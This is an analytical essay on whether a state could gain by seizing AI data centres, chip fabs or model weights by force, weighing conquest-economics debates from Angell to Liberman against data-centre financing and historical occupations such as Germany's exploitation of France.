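# Whether a State Could Gain by Seizing AI Compute or Model Weights by Force

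## What could be seized, and how a net gain is counted

Artificial intelligence depends on specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the factories that make them, all of which an army could in principle capture. It also depends on model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which are stored in the same data centres. Scholars of international relations have long asked whether conquest benefits the conqueror, and seizing these assets from a rival by force is a new case of that question. No army is known to have captured an AI data centre and kept it running, so the evidence comes from older conquests, engineers' knowledge of the hardware, and theoretical models.

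The question is now practical because compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI, is scarce. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and demand still exceeds supply, according to *AI chips*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI. The shortage is worse in China, where US export controls limit what firms may buy. Transformer reports in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* that Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, expects the chipmaker Huawei to lack capacity for at least three more years.

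The retired US general David Deptula thinks a shortfall of computing capacity could be "catastrophic" in a future war (Ma 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*). Iran struck commercial data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. After those strikes, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College wrote *Data Center Warfare* for the Modern War Institute. They suggest that new AI data centres in southern Taiwan could make seizing such sites, and perhaps preserving them, a task for a Chinese invasion force, and that Russia might attack or seize data centres in a wider war in Europe. They do not consider whether the captor would gain overall.

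### Compute, weights and fabs

Compute comes from chips that do many calculations in parallel. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) distinguishes an amount of compute, which is a count of arithmetic operations, from a rate, which is operations per second. A chip supplies compute at some rate, and producing a model uses up an amount of it. To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* sets out the method, which divides a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. This ignores memory and software, which also affect a chip's usefulness, so a count of captured H100-equivalents would be at best a rough guide to what a captor could do with them.

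Training means producing a model's weights from data. Many thousands of chips work together on one long calculation, in some cases for more than 100 days. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or work from it. Clancy and Naugle compare training to designing an aircraft and inference to flying it. A state that captured weights could skip training, but it would still need chips whenever it ran the model. A fab is a factory that makes the chips that data centres use.

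The table gives recent figures by country. The compute shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the fab capacities from the OECD's *The chip landscape*, and the model counts from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

| Asset | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute installed since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | the remainder, about 18% |
| Fab capacity for advanced logic chips, September 2025 (million wafers a month) | 0.84 | 0.39 | Taiwan 1.55 |
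| Fab capacity for standard memory chips, September 2025 (million wafers a month) | outside the top five | 2.37 | South Korea 4.58, Japan 2.21 |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5 |

The row on advanced logic understates Taiwan's position because it covers every process finer than 20 nanometres, including many used for chips other than AI chips. DW puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the most advanced chips used in AI at over 90%. That makes TSMC a chokepoint, meaning a firm or country that is the only practical source of a supply.

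AI compute can also be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a firm from a third. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and some of it is outside the United States. Chinese firms rent roughly a fifth of their compute in other countries, much of it in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. An army that seized a data centre there might inflict losses on a Malaysian landlord, a customer of an American chip supplier and a Chinese tenant.

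Location matters most to an attacker. More than four fifths of the compute in the table is in the United States or China, which are both nuclear powers. Vogt and Kollars note that being on their territory gives data centres some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. A state that invades neither country could take mostly the 18% of compute located elsewhere. The most valuable fabs, however, are in Taiwan, which China claims.

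Weights are harder to locate, since a developer can keep copies in several countries. Some are also public. Of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, 45 were available only through an interface, which lets customers send requests while the developer keeps the weights. The next largest group was open-weight models, which anyone may download, so a state would not need force to get them.

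### Seizing, stealing, destroying and blockading

Discussions of AI and war often run together four acts that leave the two sides in quite different positions.

Seizing means taking physical control of an asset by military force and keeping it for use, so the attacker gains the chips that the owner loses. The soldiers do not always have to stay, because some chips can be carried away. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) observes that single chips such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's very large processors are much harder to steal. A raid to take portable chips would avoid most of the burden of an occupation, but it would leave behind the power supply, cooling and cabling that made the chips useful.

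Force adds less when a state takes weights than when it takes chips, because hacking and spying work best on things that can be copied. If a spy copies a file of weights, the developer still has the original and may not know for months that anyone else has a copy. A soldier who carries out the storage drive does not deprive the developer of the model either, if a backup exists somewhere.

Denial weakens a rival's AI without giving the attacker any working chips. The simplest form is to destroy an asset, which leaves the attacker nothing to use. Iran's strikes in the Gulf were of this kind. A blockade cuts off chips, electricity, spare parts or data connections, and it can be reversed. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine a direct Chinese attack on Malaysia, but they think Beijing could press for American firms to lose access to data centres there, or curtail the flow of data from Johor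 to Singapore. Clancy and Naugle list other ways to degrade a rival's AI without firing a shot, including cyberattacks, interference with supply chains, and propaganda that feeds local opposition to new data centres.

An attempt at one act can end as another. If defenders wreck a data centre before the invaders reach it, the attacker bears the losses of an attempted seizure but only denies the defender the use of the facility.

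### The balance sheet

A simple formula keeps the gains and costs of a seizure in order:

**Net gain = (chance of capturing the asset intact × usable share × discounted value of its output over its remaining life) − cost of fighting − cost of occupation − lost credit and trade**

The *chance of capturing the asset intact* is the probability that the attacker gains control of the asset while it could still work. The *usable share* is the fraction of the asset's former output that the attacker can obtain with the staff, power, software and supplies it can find. The *discounted value* is the total value of what the asset would have produced for its original owner, after running costs, in each year until it wears out or becomes obsolete. Later years count for less because money now is worth more than the same money later.

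On the other side, the *cost of fighting* covers deaths, destroyed equipment and the opportunity cost, which is what the soldiers, money and equipment would otherwise have produced. The *cost of occupation* covers the garrisons, administration, repression and repairs needed to hold the place. *Lost credit and trade* covers lenders who charge more or refuse to lend, suppliers who stop delivering, and sanctions.

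The numbers in this example are invented. A group of data centres has four years of useful life left, and the discounted value of its output in those years is $10 billion, $6 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion, or $20 billion in all. The attacker has a 50% chance of capturing it intact and, if it does, could get 40% of its former output. The expected prize is 0.5 × 0.4 × 20, or $4 billion. Fighting costs $3 billion, occupation $1 billion, and lost credit and trade $5 billion, so the attacker ends up $5 billion worse off on average.

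With costs of $9 billion and an even chance of intact capture, the attacker would have to run the data centres at 90% of their former output to break even. If repairs take the whole first year, which is the most valuable, what is left is worth $10 billion instead of $20 billion, and the expected prize drops to $2 billion. The three factors on the gain side multiply, so a low value for any one of them reduces the whole expected gain, whereas the attacker must pay most of the costs even if the attack fails.

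The formula treats its terms as independent, but an attacker that holds back its missiles to spare the machinery raises the chance of intact capture and probably loses more soldiers. It also counts all the war's losses and expense against the data centre, which is wrong if the state would have fought anyway. Sherry Hsiao argues, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, that Beijing's interest in Taiwan predates the AI race and does not rest on economic benefit. Hsiao cites a proposal by Chinese regulators to stop local companies from having advanced chips made abroad, which would be an odd policy for a government that planned to capture Taiwan's fabs. But a government that expected a war to wreck those fabs would also want its industry to do without them, so the proposal is weaker evidence than it looks. If Hsiao is right about the motive,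 the formula should count only the extra losses and expense of taking a fab in working order during a war fought for something else.

#### The next best way to get the same thing

A seizure should be compared with the best option that does not require an attack, rather than with doing nothing, so a profitable seizure can still be a mistake. Suppose the attacker in the example could obtain the full former output, raising the expected prize to $10 billion and the net gain to $1 billion. If buying or renting compute would have left the same state $3 billion ahead, the seizure leaves it $2 billion worse off than that alternative.

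China, for example, has several ways to get compute and model capabilities without force, even under export controls. ChinaTalk counts four sources of Chinese compute: legal purchases, smuggling, domestic production and remote access to chips abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Domestic production is weak, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Instead of seizing weights, China can use open-weight models or copy some of another model's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on the other's outputs.

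The alternatives to force change with policy. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule under which suppliers need a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce it firmly. To the extent that it does, renting becomes a worse option and force looks better by comparison, even though the drawbacks of force are no smaller.

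#### Wealth and relative power

A state may care as much about its position against a rival as about the money counted so far, and a seizure can help one while hurting the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival has 100 units of compute and the attacker has 20, a gap of 80. The attacker seizes 30 units and can use 40% of them. It now has 32 units and the rival has 70, so the gap has shrunk to 38, less than half of what it was. But the world has lost 18 units of working compute, and the attacker may well have spent more than its 12 new units are worth.

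If the attacker had destroyed the 30 units instead, the gap would have fallen to 50. Seizure closed the gap by 42 units, of which 30 came from the rival's loss and only 12 from the attacker's gain. An argument from relative power is therefore often an argument for denying the rival those units, and the case for seizing them has to rest on the extra 12. Adding the two accounts together would hide this, and would also require a price for a unit of advantage over a rival, which no market provides.

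### Two meanings of "conquest pays"

The best-known modern study of the subject, Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), counts fewer costs and benefits. Liberman, a political scientist, found that ruthless occupiers could profit from industrial economies. According to Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, his calculation excluded the costs of the fighting, sanctions by outside states, the benefit of neutralising a hostile neighbour, and the value of strategic territory. Two of these are costs and two are benefits, so the exclusions don't all make conquest look more profitable. The calculation covers only the economic return from holding a place the conqueror already has. Liberman also studied only occupations in which the conqueror got as far as trying to extract something, which amounts to assuming that capture is certain.

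"Conquest pays" can mean that an occupied economy yields more than it costs to hold, or that the whole war leaves the attacker better off. Liberman defended the first claim and conceded that the second is usually false. In the data-centre example, an attacker that is already inside gets 40% of $20 billion, or $8 billion, and is $7 billion ahead after spending $1 billion on the occupation. It is $5 billion behind if the count starts from the decision to attack.

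The narrow figure is still useful, for a reason Brooks attributes to Liberman. If captured industry is profitable to whoever holds it, then only factors the figure leaves out, such as military deterrence and other states' willingness to resist, can keep an ambitious government from trying to seize it.

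## Credit: whether confiscation destroys the wealth it takes

The British journalist Norman Angell (1909), in *The Great Illusion*, denied even the narrow claim that an occupied economy can yield more than it costs to hold. He argued that modern wealth depends so heavily on credit that a conqueror who seizes that wealth destroys it and also damages his own country. If the same is true of AI, a captured data centre could be worthless to its captor even with every chip intact.

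Angell wrote in the book's preface that war was possible but futile, meaning that even a complete victory could not secure the moral or material ends that people fight for. In a letter from March 1913, which he reprinted in his 1921 sequel, *The Fruits of Victory*, he called war extremely likely. Many people nonetheless remember the book as a prediction that war had become impossible, and so think the events of 1914 refuted it. Angell's thesis concerns what a winner can gain, so the fair test is what happened to money and property once war came.

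### Angell's argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Much of the wealth of an industrial country consists of claims on other people, such as bank balances, bonds, shares and trade debts. A claim is worth only what its holder expects to collect.
2. A conqueror who confiscates property breaks the contracts behind these claims. Holders of similar claims take fright and try to sell.
3. Banks in different countries hold one another's claims, so the losses reach the conqueror's own banks and firms and grow larger than the loot.
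4. A conqueror who wants to avoid those losses must leave property with its owners, and then he has gained nothing.

Angell illustrated the last step with Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany annexed from France in 1871. The annexation brought more wealth within Germany's borders, but the inhabitants kept their farms and factories and paid the imperial treasury the same amount per head as the Prussians who had conquered them.

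In his best-known case, a German army loots the Bank of England. The other British banks keep their reserves there, so depositors rush to every bank in the country and all the banks stop paying. London also guarantees bills of exchange, which are written promises to pay for goods on a set date, usually two or three months ahead. Merchants and banks worldwide hold these bills, and nobody will honour them. Interest rates jump in other financial centres, share prices fall, and German companies that trade on London credit fail. The looting gives each German soldier a few gold coins but wipes out the general's own bank balance. German financiers then press their government to promise to respect private property, above all bank reserves.

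A second case is closer to a data centre, because the conqueror tries to run what he has taken. Britain annexes the port of Hamburg and confiscates the property in it. Hamburg's bonds and company shares become worthless, which ruins the German banks and insurers that hold them, and those banks owe money in London. Britain then needs loans to repair the port, but lenders have just seen it cancel the previous owners' titles, so they refuse or ask for extortionate interest. Nobody will buy the port either. Britain has to confirm the original owners' rights before it can do business there.

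Angell thought investors already understood this. Belgium was almost undefended, yet its 3% bonds sold at 96, while the equivalent bonds of heavily armed Germany sold at 82. He inferred that financiers expected any conqueror of Belgium to leave its wealth alone.

### Jones's reply and the crisis of 1914

In *The Economics of War and Conquest*, the Glasgow economist J. H. Jones (1915) agreed that wars of conquest lose money but rejected most of Angell's reasons. Jones accepted that conquest is "futile" in the sense that the gains are smaller than the cost of the war, but denied that there are no gains at all. For instance, a victorious Germany could force Britain to tax every country's goods except Germany's. The world as a whole might lose twenty shillings by this while Germany gained ten.

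Jones also explained the bond prices differently. Treaties and the armies of larger powers protected the small states, and Germany paid more to borrow partly because it was still a net borrower from abroad. The prices therefore did not show that investors thought conquest was harmless to property.

Jones argued that modern finance had changed how wealth could be taken but had not made taking it impossible. A conqueror can't take home a train journey, but he can take the engines and rails and run trains in his own country. He could also demand two battleships a year as tribute. Economically, tribute is the same as a gift, and nobody thought it impossible for Australia to give Britain a warship.

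His strongest point is that governments forbid trade with the enemy at the start of a war, so by the time an army arrives, there is much less credit between the two countries for it to destroy. In Angell's story, by contrast, German and British banks are still dealing with each other when the army reaches London, so the looting can ruin both.

The financial crisis of summer 1914 supports Jones's argument. Austria's ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July started a rush for cash, and within days stock exchanges across Europe had closed. Foreign merchants could no longer send money to London, which threatened the firms that had guaranteed their bills and the banks that had lent against those bills. Although no German soldiers had come near its vaults, the Bank of England's reserve fell from £27 million on 29 July to £10 million on 7 August. The Bank raised its lending rate from 3% to 10% in three days.

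Governments then repaired much of the damage. Britain kept its banks closed for three extra days, issued new Treasury notes and let debtors postpone payment. From 13 August the Bank of England bought stranded bills, with the state guaranteeing it against loss. Jones thought the state might lose £40 million or £50 million on these guarantees, but judged the harm far smaller than people had feared. Germany's central bank stopped exchanging notes for gold and doubled its note issue in about three weeks, from roughly £95 million to £194 million.

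Angell was therefore right that the great powers' finances were linked closely enough for a war between them to hurt everyone's banks, but wrong that confiscation would trigger the damage. War itself causes most of the loss of credit, so an attacker loses that credit whether or not its troops take anything. In a war fought for other reasons, seizing assets adds little to the loss.

### Angell's defence in 1921

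The peace settlement tested Angell's argument a second time, because the victors took German private property on a large scale. In *The Fruits of Victory* Angell admitted that he had not expected this, since he had assumed that winners would go on respecting private property, as they had increasingly done for five hundred years. But he maintained that the confiscations had proved as futile as he had predicted. Before the war French investors could sell their claims on Germany in any market, even though France had no means of forcing Germany to pay. In 1921, although France had the dominant army in Europe, no banker would lend against the reparations Germany owed it. The franc had lost over 70% of its value.

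The comparison proves less than Angell wanted. By the figures in his own notes, France had spent about 233 billion francs on the war and covered only 43 billion from revenue. Borrowing on that scale would have weakened the franc even if France had confiscated nothing. The reparations evidence is better, because it shows that an army cannot make a promise creditworthy when the debtor lacks the means to pay. But that evidence concerns future payments from a crippled economy, and the value of a machine the victor has already taken home does not depend on the loser's prosperity.

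### The frozen Russian reserves

A more recent case tests whether interfering with financial claims harms those who do it. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies blocked the Russian central bank from using about $300 billion of its reserves, roughly half the total. Most of it was in Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. On Angell's reasoning, other governments should have quickly moved their savings out of dollars and euros.

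The dollar and euro shares of reserves changed rather little. In the International Monetary Fund's survey, the dollar's share slipped from about 59% at the end of 2021 to about 58% at the end of 2024, in line with a decline that began around 2000, and the euro's share stayed near 20%. The clearest reaction was in gold, which no foreign government can freeze if a country stores it at home. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average in the previous decade.

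Two features of the case limit what it proves. The countries that imposed the freeze issue nearly all the main reserve currencies, so a nervous government had few other places to put its money, a protection that a lone conqueror would lack. These countries also froze the money without confiscating it. European governments took the profits that Euroclear earned on the Russian assets but did not take the assets. In December 2025 they chose to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on their own credit after Belgium objected to a loan based on the frozen funds. Fear of the consequences Angell described still influenced them, although the measured consequences had been small.

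Russia's side of the case matters more to a state considering an attack. Its central bank raised interest rates from 9.5% to 20% and restricted the movement of money abroad. The economy shrank by only one or two per cent in 2022 and grew the next year, helped by high energy prices. An invader can evidently survive a large loss of credit while other countries still buy its exports. The freeze was also a response to the invasion itself, before Russia had confiscated much, which fits Jones's account of 1914.

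### How data centres are financed

AI companies used to pay for data centres mostly out of their profits, but they now borrow heavily. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Amazon's business generated $42.4 billion in cash in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 55% of the $77.3 billion it spent on property and equipment. Eufinger and Sakasai (2026) estimate that AI accounts for roughly 30% of the net new supply of highly rated corporate bonds in dollars.

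Totals for AI-related debt depend on what is counted. A Federal Reserve measure had passed $680 billion by October 2026, but it omits some private deals. Moltzen adds that the Fed counts over $3 trillion more in leases and guarantees that do not appear as debt in the companies' accounts. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the Bank of England puts the largest cloud companies' potential exposure, including debt, at just over $4 trillion.

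Leases and guarantees are so large because the company that uses a data centre often does not own it. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes the usual arrangement. A separate company builds or buys the site with money from investors and private lenders. The technology company takes a minority stake and signs a long lease or commits to buying the computing capacity, and it may guarantee some of the debt. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is one such arrangement, a $27 billion joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl, according to IESE Insight, a business-school publication.

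The lenders' security is thus largely a promise by Meta or Amazon to keep paying. Pension funds, insurers and banks hold the debt, and banks also provide the separate companies with credit lines. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that BIS economists warn these lines could carry losses into the banking system. This chain resembles the one in Angell's Hamburg, where the trouble began with bonds that banks and insurers held.

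### What a seizure destroys and what it leaves

The table shows what would probably happen to each part of a data centre's value if an army took the site undamaged.

| Part of the value | For the owner and lenders | For the captor |
|---|---|---|
| Lease payments | Stop, or become a legal dispute | Cannot collect them |
| Cloud customers | Move to other providers | Gains few or none |
| Share price | Falls | Never owned the shares |
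| Loans on the site | Lenders face losses | Does not repay them |
| Chips, power and cooling equipment | Lost | Can still compute |

The first three rows fit Angell's argument well. He argued that the dividends of British railways would disappear under a German occupation if the occupiers stopped people from spending money on travel. A cloud business's profits also depend on customers, and foreign customers are unlikely to send their data to an occupying army. Much of the market value of AI companies rests on profits that investors expect in later years. BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) notes that share prices have run far ahead of what debt markets imply. A state that seized a company's buildings would get none of those expected profits.

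The last two rows do not fit. A chip performs the same calculations whoever owns it, and the lenders cannot make the captor repay them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site cost $10 billion, of which lenders supplied $8 billion, and that its tenant paid $2 billion a year in rent. The captor would not collect that rent. But if it would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion a year for the same computing, and the site costs $0.4 billion a year to run, it saves $1.1 billion a year by using equipment that the lenders mostly paid for.

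Angell's argument that a conqueror must either leave property alone or destroy its profits assumes that the conqueror wants money from other people, as rent, dividends or a sale price. A government that uses captured chips to train its own models or break codes needs no tenant or buyer. Angell foresaw part of this objection, that a robber who takes goods without exchange can disregard lost profits. He answered that a conqueror controls only one party in a long chain of trades. If Germany took the money that a Glasgow suburb spends on the cinema, the newly rich Germans might spend it on French champagne, and the German manufacturer of film projectors would lose a customer. Jones dismissed this as the old fallacy that there is only so much work to go round. Even if Angell was right about Glasgow, his answer does not apply to a captor that uses the computing itself. It does apply if the captor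 tries to sell computing abroad or borrow against the site, which would put it in the position of the British in Hamburg.

Seizing a data centre is also less likely to cause a general collapse than seizing the Bank of England, which held the other banks' reserves. No single data centre has that role, and the whole Hyperion venture accounts for less than 1% of the $4 trillion exposure. An invasion of Taiwan would threaten far more of the debt, because lenders to unfinished data centres are counting on TSMC to supply the chips. A captor might welcome those losses if they fell mainly on its rival, though Angell refused to count a rival's losses as a gain.

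### The costs that remain

A state that seizes chips and runs them itself may still frighten investors. In 1911, when France and Germany came close to war over Morocco, French investors sold German securities, German banks got into difficulty, and the German government gave way under pressure from its own financiers. Jones thought Germany had learned from this, because the crisis of 1914 moved too fast for many French investors to get their money out. Speed and preparation can reduce the immediate outflow, but they don't make anyone willing to lend afterwards. Lenders to AI companies already react to ordinary business risk. The extra yield on the largest cloud companies' bonds due in 2035, compared with US government bonds, rose from 0.44 to 1.05 percentage points in a year, according to Mint's *The AI bond bonanza could be a big problem* (2026). A state that had seized foreign property,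 and its companies, would probably face a much larger increase.

A country with large savings abroad risks losing far more to sanctions than it could gain by capturing one AI campus. China has over $3 trillion in foreign reserves, so the permanent loss of 1% of them would exceed the $27 billion cost of the Hyperion campus. The risk remains even though a freeze is not always permanent and China could move some reserves out of reach beforehand.

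The captor would face problems with insurance and legal title for as long as it kept the equipment. After the 2022 invasion, Russian airlines kept about 400 aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies. The airlines still flew the planes within Russia, but avoided countries where the owners could have had them impounded. The owners claimed on their insurance, and in 2025 the High Court in London ordered insurers to pay one owner, AerCap, about $1 billion. Insurers that have borne such losses charge more to cover property near a possible war, or exclude war altogether. The captor could hardly buy foreign insurance for the stolen equipment, so it would bear the risk of fire, sabotage and bombing alone.

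The law of war gives the original owners a strong claim. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid an occupying army to confiscate private property. The army may requisition goods and services for its needs in the occupied area, and should pay for them. It may also seize privately owned munitions and equipment for transmitting news, but must return them and settle compensation when peace is made. A captor might argue that a data centre transmits information and so falls under this exception. That argument is stronger for network cables and routers than for chips that train a model. Even if it succeeded, the captor could use the chips but would not own them.

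Courts have enforced these rules long after the event. During the Second World War, Japan took oil from private Dutch companies' fields in Sumatra to supply its general war economy. In 1956 the Court of Appeal in Singapore held that this was plunder and that Japan had never owned the oil. A later buyer of captured chips would run the risk of losing them to the original owner in any country that recognised the owner's title. A captor that keeps the chips at home and never needs to sell or borrow against them can ignore the claim unless it loses the war or has to settle with the owners to get sanctions lifted.

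## What conquerors have gained from factories and oil fields

A captor that uses the machines itself can ignore the ruined shareholders, but it still needs people to run them. Many scholars doubted that the people of a modern industrial country would work for an invader. Liberman calls this the quagmire view, in which nationalism leads conquered people to strike, sabotage equipment and work slowly until the occupier spends more on policing than it collects.

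Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) compared five occupations of industrial societies and concluded that the quagmire view is mostly wrong. It measures "cumulativity", the degree to which a captured economy adds to the conqueror's own. Cumulativity is complete if the conqueror can mobilise captured resources at the same rate as its own. If a conqueror devoted 60% of its own output to a war and extracted 30% of an occupied country's output, for example, cumulativity would be 50%. Liberman estimated that, overall, a conquered country is worth at least half as much economically as a committed ally, and he thought this estimate was cautious.

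Unlike cumulativity, the usable share compares what the captor obtains with what the asset produced before the war. If the occupied economy in the example shrinks by a third, 30% of what remains is only 20% of its former output. Liberman's "half" therefore needs adjusting before it can be used in the formula for net gain.

| Occupation | Years | Liberman's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium and Luxembourg, by Germany | 1914–1918 | No significant gain |
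| Ruhr and Rhineland, by France and Belgium | 1923–1924 | No significant gain in the first phase |
| The Japanese empire in East Asia | 1910–1945 | Gain |
| Western Europe, by Germany | 1940–1944 | Large gain |
| Eastern Europe, by the Soviet Union | 1945–1989 | Gain, on evidence he called provisional |

### Why some occupiers profited

Liberman attributes the failures mainly to occupiers not being ruthless enough. Everyone in an occupied country would benefit from liberation, but a person who sabotages a train risks execution alone, so an occupier that punishes reliably can keep most people at work. Industrial societies may even be easier to coerce than farming ones. City workers can't live on food they grow themselves, as peasants can, so they have to work or starve. Good transport and communications also help the police find and punish resisters.

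Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, argued the opposite around 1990. He said that an advanced economy needs computers, foreign contacts and a free press, but that an occupier must restrict all three because they also spread subversive ideas. According to Brooks, Liberman replied that cameras, microphones and databases help the police more than they help the resistance. China has since built a technologically advanced economy under heavy censorship, which supports Liberman's view, although most of its engineers live under their own country's government, not a foreign one.

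The Ruhr shows the effect of resistance most clearly because the resistance changed while the occupier and the place stayed the same. French and Belgian troops entered this German coal and steel region on 11 January 1923, after Germany defaulted on its reparations. German officials told people not to cooperate, and the government in Berlin supported the strikers with newly printed money. France expelled officials and their families, imposed military law, and gave a control commission the power to run and tax the mines and metal industries, according to 1914-1918-online's *Ruhr Occupation* (2016). Passive resistance obstructed the occupiers until it collapsed in September.

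Liberman blames the poor results of the first months on French restraint. But a government outside the occupied area was also paying the strikers, and they gave up when hyperinflation made its money worthless. An army that seized only a cluster of data centres would face the same difficulty, since the rest of the country could pay people to refuse work.

During the First World War, the German army deported about 120,000 people from Belgium for forced labour. The deportations began in 1916 and stopped in 1917 after protests from neutral countries and within Germany. This fits Liberman's explanation. By the Second World War, the German government no longer cared about such protests.

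Extreme brutality did not guarantee a larger return, however. Western Europeans contributed far more per person to the Nazi war economy than Poles, Ukrainians or Greeks did, according to a passage from Liberman's book quoted in Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* (1996). German rule was much more murderous in the East, but the economies there were poorer and the occupiers meant to destroy much of the population. In the West, they left most factories, managers and local officials in place under threat of violence. Liberman's rule therefore applies only when the occupier's threats are believable and the occupier wants to keep the workforce.

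Japan built railways, power stations and steelworks in Korea and Manchuria, expecting to collect the return over decades. An occupier that expects to leave soon cannot wait that long and has more reason to strip the territory.

### What Germany took from France

Germany's occupation of France is the best-documented success. The armistice of June 1940 left a French government in office at Vichy, and Germany charged it "occupation costs" of 400 million francs a day. This was far more than the occupation cost. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, explain how the payments worked:

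1. The Bank of France credited the money to a German account.
2. German agencies spent the francs on French goods. The official exchange rate of 20 francs to the mark overvalued the mark by at least half, so goods were also cheap for soldiers who had marks to spend.
3. The Vichy government decided how to find the money. It raised about 30% from taxes and 36% from borrowing, and created the remaining 34%.
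4. Wage and price controls, rationing and pressure on banks to buy government bonds held back the inflation that the new money would have caused.

The occupier therefore did not need its own tax collectors. French officials did most of the administration, and sellers received payment in their own currency, which gave them a reason to keep producing.

| Year | Share of French GDP paid to Germany | Amount (billion francs, rounded) |
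|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part of the year) | about 19% | 82 |
| 1941 | about 37% | 144 |
| 1942 | about 37% | 157 |
| 1943 | about 55% | 274 |
| 1944 (part of the year) | about 28% | 206 |

Occhino and colleagues put the inflation-adjusted total at 479 billion francs, or 111% of France's 1939 GDP. The indemnity Germany imposed on France in 1871 was 25% of one year's GDP. The reparations demanded of Germany after the First World War were about 83% of one year's GDP, and Germany defaulted on them.

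The total leaves out property that the Germans took without compensation, which the historian Alan Milward valued at 154 billion francs in 1938 prices. About a third of it was military equipment. France also exported goods to Germany on credit, and by the end of 1943 Germany owed it almost 119 billion francs. But official GDP leaves out a large black market, so the payments were a smaller share of France's actual output than the table suggests.

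Francs were useful to Germany only if there was something to buy. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports that Germany could not spend all the money at first, and that it cut the charge to 300 million francs a day in 1941 before raising it to 500 million by 1943. Germany also conscripted 649,000 French civilians for its factories. Together with the prisoners of war working there, they made up about a tenth of the French labour force.

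Scherner and White, in *Paying for Hitler's War*, report an estimate that foreign funds covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. The historian Götz Aly put the share paid by plunder at 70%, including property stolen from Jews in Germany and Austria, but Tooze questions that claim in *Chartbook 186 Solicitous dictatorship*. Even the lower estimate rules out the strict quagmire view, because occupied populations could not have paid for a quarter of Germany's war if they had successfully withheld their labour.

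Germany took a much larger share of output from some occupied countries than from others that were about equally advanced. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered about a tenth. Scherner and White attribute such differences to politics. German control was also incomplete everywhere. Dutch farmers, for instance, hid or privately sold around 20–25% of the country's farm output.

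The French economy meanwhile shrank. According to The Wilson Quarterly, Germany took 92% of the country's oil and cut off 40% of its coal. Liberman attributes the economic decline to such shortages rather than to resistance. Both reduce output, but an occupier can relieve only the shortages by sending coal. Occhino and colleagues estimate that the payments burdened the French as much as a 16% cut in consumption lasting twenty years. This figure measures the harm to France, and Germany gained less than that to the extent that the occupation wasted French output instead of transferring it.

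### Easy targets and the Soviet empire

Brooks accepts that ruthless occupiers can suppress resistance but doubts that Liberman's cases, all of them successful conquests, are typical. Some qualities that make a country easy to conquer, such as a demoralised army and a population unwilling to make great sacrifices, also make it easy to exploit. France fell to Germany in six weeks and then paid its occupier. Britain fought on, so nobody knows how its workers would have behaved under German rule, but Brooks suspects they would have resisted strongly. Liberman's sample excludes Vietnam after 1946 and Afghanistan after 1979 because their people kept fighting.

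In the formula, the chance of capture and the usable share therefore tend to be high or low together. An analyst who applies the French rate of extraction to a country that would fight as hard as Britain did will overestimate the prize. The bias matters less to a conqueror that attacks only soft targets, since Liberman's cases are relevant there. But a state that wants AI chips has less choice of target, because most of the chips are in the United States and China.

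Brooks also objects to the case of the Soviet empire, the only one of the five that continued long after 1945. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war, but little from the other countries it occupied. Later it subsidised its allies by selling them oil below the world price and overpaying for their manufactured goods. In 1988 a report that shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, put the subsidy at $17 billion a year. A study by the research organisation RAND estimated that the whole Soviet empire cost as much as 3% of Soviet gross national product in 1980, with Eastern Europe accounting for 64% of that, or nearly 2% of GNP.

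Liberman argued that the empire still left the Soviet Union better off, because the East European countries spent more on their armed forces than they received in subsidies, and those forces added to Soviet power. Brooks replied that nobody could count on Czechoslovak, Hungarian or Polish troops to fight for Moscow after Soviet interventions or martial law in their countries. It is also unclear whether military help belongs in an account that leaves out strategic benefits.

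Their dispute over Soviet garrisons is harder to settle. Liberman notes that the army had to intervene on a large scale only three times in over forty years, so he counts most of the troops as a defence against NATO rather than a cost of keeping order. Brooks points out that Eastern Europe may have been quiet because the troops were there. The evidence fits both readings, and the cost of the occupation depends on which is right. Brooks's argument about the subsidies is much stronger than Liberman's, and Soviet leaders themselves came to regard the empire as a burden.

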